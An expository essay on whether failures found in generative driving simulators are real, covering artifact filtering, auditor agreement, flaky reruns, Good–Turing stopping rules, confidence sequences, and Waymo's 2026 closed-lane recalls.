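On the TeraSim pool, WM-Cov's advantage over simpler methods is smaller than one would expect from its 99 valid failures. Ranking the events by risk alone or by realism also kept out every artifact. Random selection covered slightly more than WM-Cov, 0.236 against 0.229, though the coverage formula doesn't exclude artifacts, so part of random selection's coverage may come from traces that can't count as evidence. WM-Cov's main advantage here was that it found almost as many failures as the risk ranking while covering about two and a half times as much.

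These artifacts also seem to have been easy to recognise. The logs contain 140 collisions with pedestrians, 90 with vehicles, and 989 cases of hard braking. The total of 230 collisions is exactly the number of valid failures, so apparently every collision was labelled a valid failure and every artifact was a case of hard braking. If so, an auditor could have identified all the valid failures by checking for a collision. This pool therefore doesn't test the harder task of telling a real collision from one that the simulator caused.

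The mixed pool was a harder test because some of its artifacts looked very dangerous. Ranking by risk selected 25 of them, while ranking by realism selected none. However, the traces selected by realism included only three of the six failure modes, and WM-Cov's included all six.

Cui and colleagues also varied the share of misleading traces in the pool from 10% to 55%. At the lowest share, about 26 of every 100 traces selected by risk ranking were artifacts, and at the highest, 67 were. Artifacts were more common among the selected traces than in the pool at every level, so searching a generated world for the most alarming runs can turn up a disproportionate number of artifacts. WM-Cov selected no artifacts at any level, although the number of valid failures it selected fell from 81 to 57.

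### Is zero artifacts informative?

WM-Cov selected no artifacts, but this is impressive only if the method had to recognise them. Its selection score subtracts a term for artifact risk, A, which Cui and colleagues define so that invalid scenarios and artifact failures receive a high penalty. If they set A from the labels, a large enough penalty will exclude every labelled artifact as long as the pool contains at least 100 other traces with higher scores, whether or not the labels are correct.

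The paper doesn't give a formula for A. It describes calculating A before labelling the traces, which suggests that the two could be independent. Cui and colleagues have released their scripts and evidence tables, where it is important to check whether the calculation of A uses a trace's label.

Even an independent score would have made little difference on the TeraSim pool, because the 100 riskiest events were all valid failures and were also among the most realistic. Their average realism score was 0.86, the same as that of the 100 most realistic events. A simple rule that assigned scores by type of event could have produced this match.

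A better test would calculate A from each trace alone and choose the 100 traces. People who hadn't seen the scores would then label the traces.

### How far the auditors agreed

Cui and colleagues audited a sample of 141 traces that included valid failures, safety-critical events, duplicates, artifacts and safe runs. Every trace labelled an artifact was one, and no artifact got another label (precision and recall were both 1.00). Across all the labels, however, there was exact agreement on only 58 of the 141 traces (0.411).

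Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected if both sets of labels had the same overall proportions but were otherwise unrelated, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cui and colleagues report 0.281, which implies a chance agreement rate (pₑ) of about 0.18. Chance alone would therefore produce about 26 matches, leaving room for 115 more. The actual number of matches was 32 above chance, or 28% of the possible improvement.

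Auditors disagreed mostly about duplicates, perhaps partly because the labels overlap. An auditor has to call a trace either a valid failure or a duplicate failure, but a second real collision of the same kind is both. Auditors might agree more often if they were asked separately whether the planner caused the failure and whether the same fault had appeared before.

Narrower rules can be much more consistent. Zhu and colleagues use an automatic rule to decide whether a planner has stalled, meaning it stopped early without good reason. A stop does not count as a stall if the human driver also stopped, a stop line is close ahead, or another road user blocks the way. The rule matched manual inspection in 47 of 48 events.

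The perfect scores for artifacts also need some caution. If the five kinds of trace had equal shares of the sample, it contained about 28 artifacts. Recognising all 28 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing about 10% of artifacts in the long run. Cui and colleagues, who developed the method, also reviewed all the disagreements themselves, so the audit was not independent.

### The cost of a wrong label

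A filter with a low error rate can still leave many artifacts among the failures it accepts. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of the 690 artifacts in the TeraSim pool and wrongly rejects 5% of the 230 valid failures. It would accept about 34 artifacts and 219 valid failures, and discard about 11 valid ones. About 14% of the accepted failures would then be false.

The share of accepted failures that are false grows as the planner improves. If the simulator still produced 690 artifacts but the planner had only 23 real failures, the same filter would accept 34 artifacts and 22 real failures, so about 61% of the accepted failures would be false. Developers might then make the filter stricter, which would discard more of the few real failures left.

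Discarding a real failure is more dangerous than keeping a simulator artifact. Engineers who investigate an artifact lose time looking for a fault in the planner, but they may discover that the simulator caused the failure. Once a filter has rejected a real failure, nobody has a reason to look at it again, so the fault stays in the car, the estimated failure rate falls, and the failure mode may go unlisted.

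These mistakes are also unlikely to be random. When a planner brakes for a shadow or swerves around nothing, the run looks like a simulator error. The strangest faults are therefore the easiest to dismiss, especially for a developer who would prefer the simulator to be at fault. A disputed failure should stay unresolved, like an incomplete run, until someone establishes its cause.

### Collisions that the simulator removes

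A simulator can also make a real failure look like a pass. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam recordings of accidents and gave the world models Vista and GEM a frame from about half a second before each collision, along with the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12.

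The generated car often left its intended path, for instance by stopping in time. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or the other vehicle swerved or faded away. The researchers attribute this to training data in which almost every dangerous situation ends safely. When they trained a model on crash videos as well as ordinary driving, it generated the collision in 86 scenes. It also generated a false collision in 4 of 50 ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 1 of 50 each for Vista and GEM.

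If a simulator shows only 9% of the collisions a planner would cause, the measured collision rate will be about one-eleventh of the true rate, even if every collision shown is valid. Auditing only the apparent failures can't correct this, so testers should also examine a random sample of the passes. DriveArena is less prone to this error because it calculates collisions from tracked positions.

### Reruns and control runs

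The simplest way to investigate a failed test is to rerun it, but the result may differ even with the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes among the possible causes of variation. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of driving tests were flaky, meaning that the same test could pass or fail. The researchers discarded these tests, which was reasonable for building a dataset, but doing so in a safety test could remove the situations that the planner barely handles.

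Rerunning the scenario with new seeds shows how often the failure happens, but a handful of clean reruns can't show that the original crash was an artifact. If a planner really does crash with 20% of seeds, ten new seeds will all produce clean runs about 11% of the time. If it crashes with 5% of seeds, that rises to about 60%.

A second simulator provides more independent evidence. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three conventional simulators. They treated a failure as valid only if the system also failed on the same road in the other simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in two of the simulators but not in the third.

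When the search for failures used one simulator, only 47% of the failures it found were valid in this sense. Searching in two simulators separately and combining the results raised this to 65%. Sorokin and colleagues' method, which runs every candidate road in both simulators during the search, reached 70%.

Comparing results across two simulators helps in deciding which failures to investigate first, but it can't settle what caused them. Both simulators may share a defect, such as artificial-looking images that confuse a planner trained on real ones. If the planner fails in only one simulator, the pass in the other may be the wrong result. The comparison is also harder with generative world models, because two models given the same opening frames may soon generate different traffic.

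A more direct way to find the cause of failures is to run a driver known to be safe in the same generated world. Zhu and colleagues ran this control with the recorded human path, which completed all 90 test events. With 95% confidence, the simulator would therefore cause a careful driver to fail in at most 3.3% of such events, or about three in 90. Simulator faults of this kind could explain only a small part of the 16 failures of their initial planner, but most of the roughly four failures of their best version.

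But the control covers only views along the human driver's path. If a planner drifts towards the kerb, the model has to generate views that the control did not include.

In a simulator that tracks positions separately from the images, engineers can test what caused a failure by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a planner in DriveArena hits an oncoming car. Engineers can return to the last moment when the planner could have avoided the crash, keep every position the same, and generate the images ten times with different seeds. If the planner brakes in nine of the ten runs, the original image probably caused the crash. If it never brakes, the images are a less likely explanation, provided that the oncoming car is clearly visible in them. This kind of test could serve as the procedure for attributing failures that level L3 requires.

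### Predicting where a world model goes wrong

Researchers have also built programs that estimate when a generated video has departed from reality, without real footage for comparison. The results so far come from robots and games, and nobody has shown that they carry over to driving.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a detector for robot arms. It receives eight generated frames, the robot's commands and two earlier images. It learned to predict a score based on image quality and on how closely generated frames matched real ones in appearance, depth and movement.

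They tested the detector on 50 short clips from a simulated environment. People had judged 18 of the clips to contain hallucinations, meaning generated events that depart from what would really have happened. Across all 576 pairs of a hallucinated clip and a clip without hallucinations, the detector gave the hallucinated clip the worse score in 540 (94%), where guessing would average 50%. A standard measure of image quality did so in only 31%. The hallucinated clips in this sample usually had better image quality, so testers who discard the worst-looking clips might keep the hallucinated ones.

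Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use three signals that require no labels and no further training:

- They turn the model's prediction into an image, convert the image back into the model's internal code, and measure how much the code has changed.
- They measure how much the prediction shifts between successive steps of removing noise.
- They repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results differ.

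They divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes would otherwise look unreliable. On about 9,000 short sequences from 200 simulated control tasks and games, the correlation between each signal and how badly the generated video went wrong was about 0.80 in absolute value. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between easy and difficult tasks, so the signals may be less useful for comparing two left turns at the same junction. Repeating a prediction also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

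A warning from any of these detectors is a reason to examine a run, but it isn't enough to dismiss a failure. The planner might have failed even without the hallucination, for example if the generator distorted a building that had no effect on the planner, or if a car disappeared only after the crash. Chen and colleagues point out that a task can also fail when there is no hallucination.

### A real failure with the wrong cause

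A planner that would fail in reality may fail in the simulator for a different reason. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the same robot-control software from the same starting positions in seven world models and a reference environment. Their main results come from 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, with five versions of the software each run 50 times per task.

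The researchers divided failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. In the world models, the rates of each type were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Some difference is normal between any two sets of runs, but repeating the tests in the reference simulator produced a difference of only 6.1 points.

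The models were no better at showing where in a task the software failed. In one block-sorting task, a program failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, so engineers relying on it would work on the wrong problem. The model whose success rates correlated best with the reference, at 0.597, had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage of failure.

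World models also tended to understate how sharply performance changed. The researchers chose 60 pairs of similar conditions whose success rates differed greatly in the reference simulator. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model showed a smaller difference. In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced the success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Two world models showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement.

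Driving models may do better or worse than this. If they make similar errors, the list of failure modes would be wrong even if an auditor reasonably labeled a run a valid failure.

### Counting repeats

Whether to merge repeated failures depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a planner fails in 30 of 1,000 runs drawn at random from a scenario family. In 25 of the failures it turns across an oncoming car, in four it hits a pedestrian on the crossing, and in one it hits a cyclist.

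Merging the repeats leaves three failure modes, but the tester must count all 30 failures to estimate the failure rate, which is 3.0% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. Using the merged count would give 0.3%, ten times too low. The totals for each mode also matter for repairs, because fixing the fault with oncoming cars would reduce the failure rate to about 0.5%, while fixing the one with cyclists would barely change it.

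If the tester runs one seed again and gets the same crash, the second run adds nothing to the estimate and belongs in neither the failure count nor the total. Near-copies also add little information. If the 1,000 runs came from only 100 starting situations, each run ten times with almost identical results, they would contain about as much information as 100 independent runs. The estimate would still be 3%, but the interval would widen to about 1% to 8.5%.

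One run can also produce several events. After a collision, several cars behind may brake hard, and an event log could list the collision and each hard brake separately. For this reason, and because the TeraSim pool contains no safe runs, a tester can't divide its 230 valid failures by its 1,219 events to get a failure rate.

Cui and colleagues note that recognising duplicates requires details such as the road user involved, the lane, the time and the identity of the generated scenario. An auditor can use these details to tell that two log entries describe the same crash, but they are less useful for deciding whether two crashes have the same cause. A planner may hit one pedestrian because it detected them too late and another because it misjudged their speed. If the auditor merges the two, engineers may repair the first fault and believe they have fixed both. An auditor who treats crashes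 at 20, 30 and 40 km/h as different failure modes will count a single fault as three.

After repairing a fault, engineers can check the grouping by rerunning every failure they assigned to it. If the repair prevents 24 of the 25 crashes with oncoming cars, the remaining crash may have a different cause, or the repair may be incomplete. The tester should therefore keep every failure with its seed and starting state, including those an auditor has marked as duplicates.

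## Does a flat discovery curve mean that little is left to find?

A discovery curve shows how many different failure modes a campaign has found after each run. It usually rises quickly and then levels off, and WM-Cov's stopping rule treats the leveling off as one sign that the tester may stop. The curve levels off when few failure modes remain, but also when many remain and each is very rare, or when the tests don't cover the situations where the remaining failures occur.

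### Failure modes as species

Böhme (2018) points out in *STADS* that software testers share this problem with ecologists. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest finds the common species quickly and the rare ones slowly, and has to judge from the catch how many species remain unseen. After two centuries of classification, biologists have described about 14% of an estimated 8.7 million species. Böhme studies fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour to a species. In a driving test, each run corresponds to an insect and each failure mode to a species, with all the runs without a failure counted as one very common species.

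The most useful quantity for a stopping decision is the discovery probability, the chance that the next run shows a failure mode nobody has seen yet. The standard way to calculate it is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

discovery probability ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once. If 200 runs contain four such modes, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%.

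This works because any of the 200 runs could have come last. A run in last place would have been a discovery only if none of the other 199 showed the same failure mode. That is true of four runs, or 2%, so the next run should have about a 2% chance of being a discovery. The argument requires random, independent runs from one scenario family. The tester must also record repeated failures, because otherwise every mode would seem to have appeared only once.

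A discovery probability of 2% does not determine how many failure modes are left. There might be 20, each appearing in one run in 1,000, or 2,000, each appearing in one run in 100,000. If there were 20, another 1,000 runs would find about 13 and bring the discovery probability down to about 0.7%. If there were 2,000, the same runs would find about 20 and leave it at nearly 2%.

WM-Cov's rule uses a recent window of runs instead of the whole record, but the bound for a clean test record still applies. At 95% confidence, 20 random runs with nothing new rule out only discovery probabilities above about 14%, so one run in seven could still reveal a new failure mode. Ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 consecutive runs with nothing new. The campaign by Cui and colleagues that stopped at 66 traces was far too short for that.

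Fuzzing can reach much stricter limits because each run takes so little computing time. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants a discovery probability of at most one in 100 million, which would take about 300 million inputs with nothing new. Google's fuzzing service was already generating about 10 trillion inputs a day. One machine producing 7.5-second driving runs at real-time speed would need about 71 years to produce 300 million of them.

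### Four reasons a curve can flatten early

A discovery curve can flatten while many failure modes remain undiscovered. This can happen because the categories (bins) are too coarse, the search stays in one region, the tester picked the most informative runs first, or the generator cannot produce the missing situations, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Would more runs reveal the problem? | Would finer bins? | Would another generator? |
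|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse bins | No | Yes, even with the runs already recorded | No |
| Search confined to one region | Only if they come from the whole scenario family | Only if they include the unvisited conditions | Not if the search method stays the same |
| Best runs picked first | Yes, if they are newly generated | No | Yes, because its runs are new |
| Situation missing from the generator | No | Only by showing that a required condition never appeared | Yes, if it can produce the situation |

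Coarse bins can reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero. Suppose 200 runs contain 30 failures, and an auditor sorts the failures into collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. If each bin holds at least two failures, no failure mode has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Sorting the same failures by lighting and manoeuvre as well might produce 14 modes, five of which appear once, and the estimate becomes 5/200, or 2.5%. Bins that are too fine inflate the estimate. If the auditor treats each failure as a separate mode, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%, which is just the planner's failure rate, and the discovery curve will keep rising for as long as the planner keeps failing. Testers should therefore choose the bins before they see the results.

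A search that learns from its own results tends to return to places where it has found problems, as WM-Cov's comparison showed when selection for risk stopped early. Such a search also distorts the discovery estimate. Böhme tested the estimate with AFL, a fuzzer that favours variations on inputs that have already led to new behaviour. Over 8.2 months of fuzzing across six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns grew longer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), by Böhme and two co-authors, found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understated the remaining risk in fuzzers that adapt.

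In an adaptive search, a flat stretch of the discovery curve is a poor guide to what follows, because one discovery can lead to others. With random runs, the probability of discovering a new failure mode can only fall as the list of known ones grows. But an adaptive search that finds its first collision with a cyclist may start generating many more cyclists, which raises its chance of finding something new.

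A discovery curve flattens whatever the planner is like if the runs that add the most are picked first. Suppose a simulator has produced a pool of 1,000 runs that together contain 12 conditions. A program that always picks the run with the most new conditions might gain four with its first choice, then three, two, one, one and one. After six choices it has all 12, and the other 994 runs add nothing, but the next 1,000 runs from the same simulator could contain a thirteenth. WM-Cov's score also rewards new coverage, so its curve can flatten for the same reason. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't work on runs picked this way either, because avoiding repeats makes too many failure modes appear only once. A tester can apply the estimate to the whole pool instead, if the simulator drew the pool at random.

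A gap in the generator is the hardest of these problems to notice, because every statistic inside the simulator can still be correct. Böhme's estimates cover only the behaviour that the fuzzer can reach. If a world model never generates a police officer directing traffic, the probability of discovering the planner's mistakes with police officers in that world is zero, however many runs are done. A list of required conditions exposes the gap only if someone thought to include police officers. A second world model may have the same gap if its developers trained it on similar recordings.

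### Checking after every run

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. Testers can easily break this condition in a simulator by checking the results after every run and stopping when they like what they see.

Suppose a planner fails in exactly 5% of random runs, and a tester wants to show that its failure rate is below 5%. A tester who fixes the number of runs in advance could choose 59 and allow no failures, 93 and allow one, 124 and allow two, or 153 and allow three. Each plan would wrongly pass the planner at most 5% of the time. A tester who checks after every run can stop as soon as the results meet any one of these plans. By run 153, the chance of a wrong pass is 10.6%. With no limit on the number of runs, it would eventually reach 100%.

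The effect on discovery curves can be much larger. Suppose a planner has so many rare failure modes that every run has a 14% chance of revealing a new one. Any given 20 consecutive runs have about a 5% chance of revealing nothing new. But a campaign of 200 runs has about a 78% chance of including such a streak somewhere, and a tester whose rule is to stop after 20 runs with nothing new will stop there.

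The simplest fix is to choose the final window beforehand. When the curve looks flat, the tester draws, say, 300 fresh random runs and examines them only at the end. If the tester finds nothing new, the discovery probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. Otherwise, the tester may try again later, but each further attempt needs a stricter standard, such as a permitted chance of error that starts at 2.5% and halves each time.

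### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A more flexible solution for failure rates is the confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. It gives a new interval after every run, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason without invalidating this guarantee.

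One way to construct such a sequence is to keep a running score against each possible failure rate. Take 5% again, and suppose the tester hopes that the real rate is nearer 1%. The score starts at 1. After a run without a failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After a failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the planner really fails 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

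0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow on average, and a score like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test lasts. If it does reach 20, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 5%. The tester can do the same for every rate above 1% and discard those whose scores have reached 20. The remaining rates give an upper limit that is valid after any run.

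| Failures so far | Runs needed to rule out 5%, number of runs fixed in advance | Runs needed, checking after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

In these examples, being able to check after every run requires about a quarter more runs, a modest increase when a simulator can produce them overnight.

But the calculation is only correct if each new run has the same probability of failure as a random run from the scenario family. A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time, but it doesn't correct for how the tester chose the runs. If the planner fails in 2% of random runs but in 20% of runs chosen for their risk, the sequence will settle near 20%, and adding more of the chosen runs will only narrow it around the wrong value. If a search avoids the situations that the planner handles badly, the estimate will be too low.

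Importance weighting can correct for the choice of runs only if the tester picks them at random with known probabilities. WM-Cov always takes the highest-scoring run, so its users need a separate random sample.

### A cut-in search checked against the full answer

A stopping rule is easiest to judge when the researchers know what there was to find. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first mapped which versions of a cut-in on a simulated motorway were dangerous. The car under test drove at 30 m/s in the left lane, and another car moved into that lane ahead of it. The researchers varied the initial distance between the cars (30 to 110 metres), the other car's speed (20 to 30 m/s) and the duration of the lane change (2 to 3 seconds). They ran a grid of 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, combinations in a conventional simulator.

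They then tested whether a search could stop after far fewer runs. At each check, the program trained a small neural network on part of the results and used it to predict whether the remaining runs were dangerous. Because a search for danger collects too many dangerous runs, the program divided the possible combinations into equal cells and held back one run from each cell already sampled. The search could stop when these held-back runs covered at least 80% of the cells and the network's F₂ score reached 0.9. F₂ combines the share of dangerous runs that the network detects with the share of its warnings that are correct, giving more weight to the first.

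The program made its first check after 500 runs and then checked every 250. It stopped at 2,750, about a tenth of the full grid. By then the network also scored at least 0.9 on the grid. (The text of the paper gives 0.9 and its results table 0.947.)

The observed score had passed 0.9 several times before that, while the score on the full grid was still low. The search would have stopped too early if the coverage requirement hadn't kept it going. The observed score was probably high because the early held-back runs came from parts of the scenario that the search had already explored, where prediction was easiest.

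This is good evidence for using a coverage condition alongside any measure of convergence, as WM-Cov does. However, it comes from one scenario with three variables, and even there the rule can be met with a fifth of the cells unvisited. Nobody can run a complete grid of everything a generative world model might produce, so researchers would have to validate a rule for such a simulator on smaller problems with known answers.

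Wu and colleagues also examined the two dangerous runs that were furthest apart. In both, the car under test did not brake until the other car had almost finished changing lanes. They concluded that all the runs in one dangerous region share a cause, so engineers need to analyse only one run per region. Two runs are weak evidence for that conclusion. If a second fault occurred in the same region, this approach would hide it, as a coarse bin would.

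Another of their experiments shows why random runs can't replace searching. It used a mathematical function of four variables in which only about 4 in 100,000 points counted as dangerous, so 30,000 random points would be expected to include only one or two dangerous ones. After 30,000 points, a model based on random sampling scored 0.029 and one based on the search scored 0.962.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

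Waymo tests its software extensively in simulation and has driven hundreds of millions of miles, yet in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

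The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had been using them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It also issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but had no final remedy by the end of November. Waymo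 says that nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and that the cars hit nothing.

Roadworks are common, but these failures were rare per mile. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles a quarter on all roads, so they would have covered about 22 million between 1 October and 9 November, or about 2 million for each of the 11 incidents. A simulator that produced 100,000 km of ordinary driving a day, Baidu's figure for Apollo World, would meet such a failure about once a month if it reproduced the road perfectly. Its discovery curve would be flat between those failures. Testers could find the problem much sooner by requesting closed lanes, but they would have to include the particular signs, cones and surrounding traffic that confuse the planner.

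Whether the later incidents count as discoveries depends on how failures are grouped. If "enters a closed freeway lane" is one failure mode, Waymo found it on 11 April and every later case was a repeat. But NHTSA's record gives two possible causes, which could also occur together. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A July column in DoNews describes the first as more of a perception problem and the second as a planning problem. Engineers could repair one of these faults and still see cars enter closed lanes. Neither the June filing nor the press reports establish whether the autumn incidents came from an old fault, an incomplete repair or something new.

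The incidents also don't show what Waymo's simulations covered. DoNews assumes that Waymo trained on roadworks before its cars went on the road, but offers no evidence, and the recall filing doesn't mention simulation. Waymo may never have simulated closures like these. It may have simulated them with cones and signs that were easier to recognise than the real ones, or it may have seen the failure in simulation and believed it had fixed the problem.
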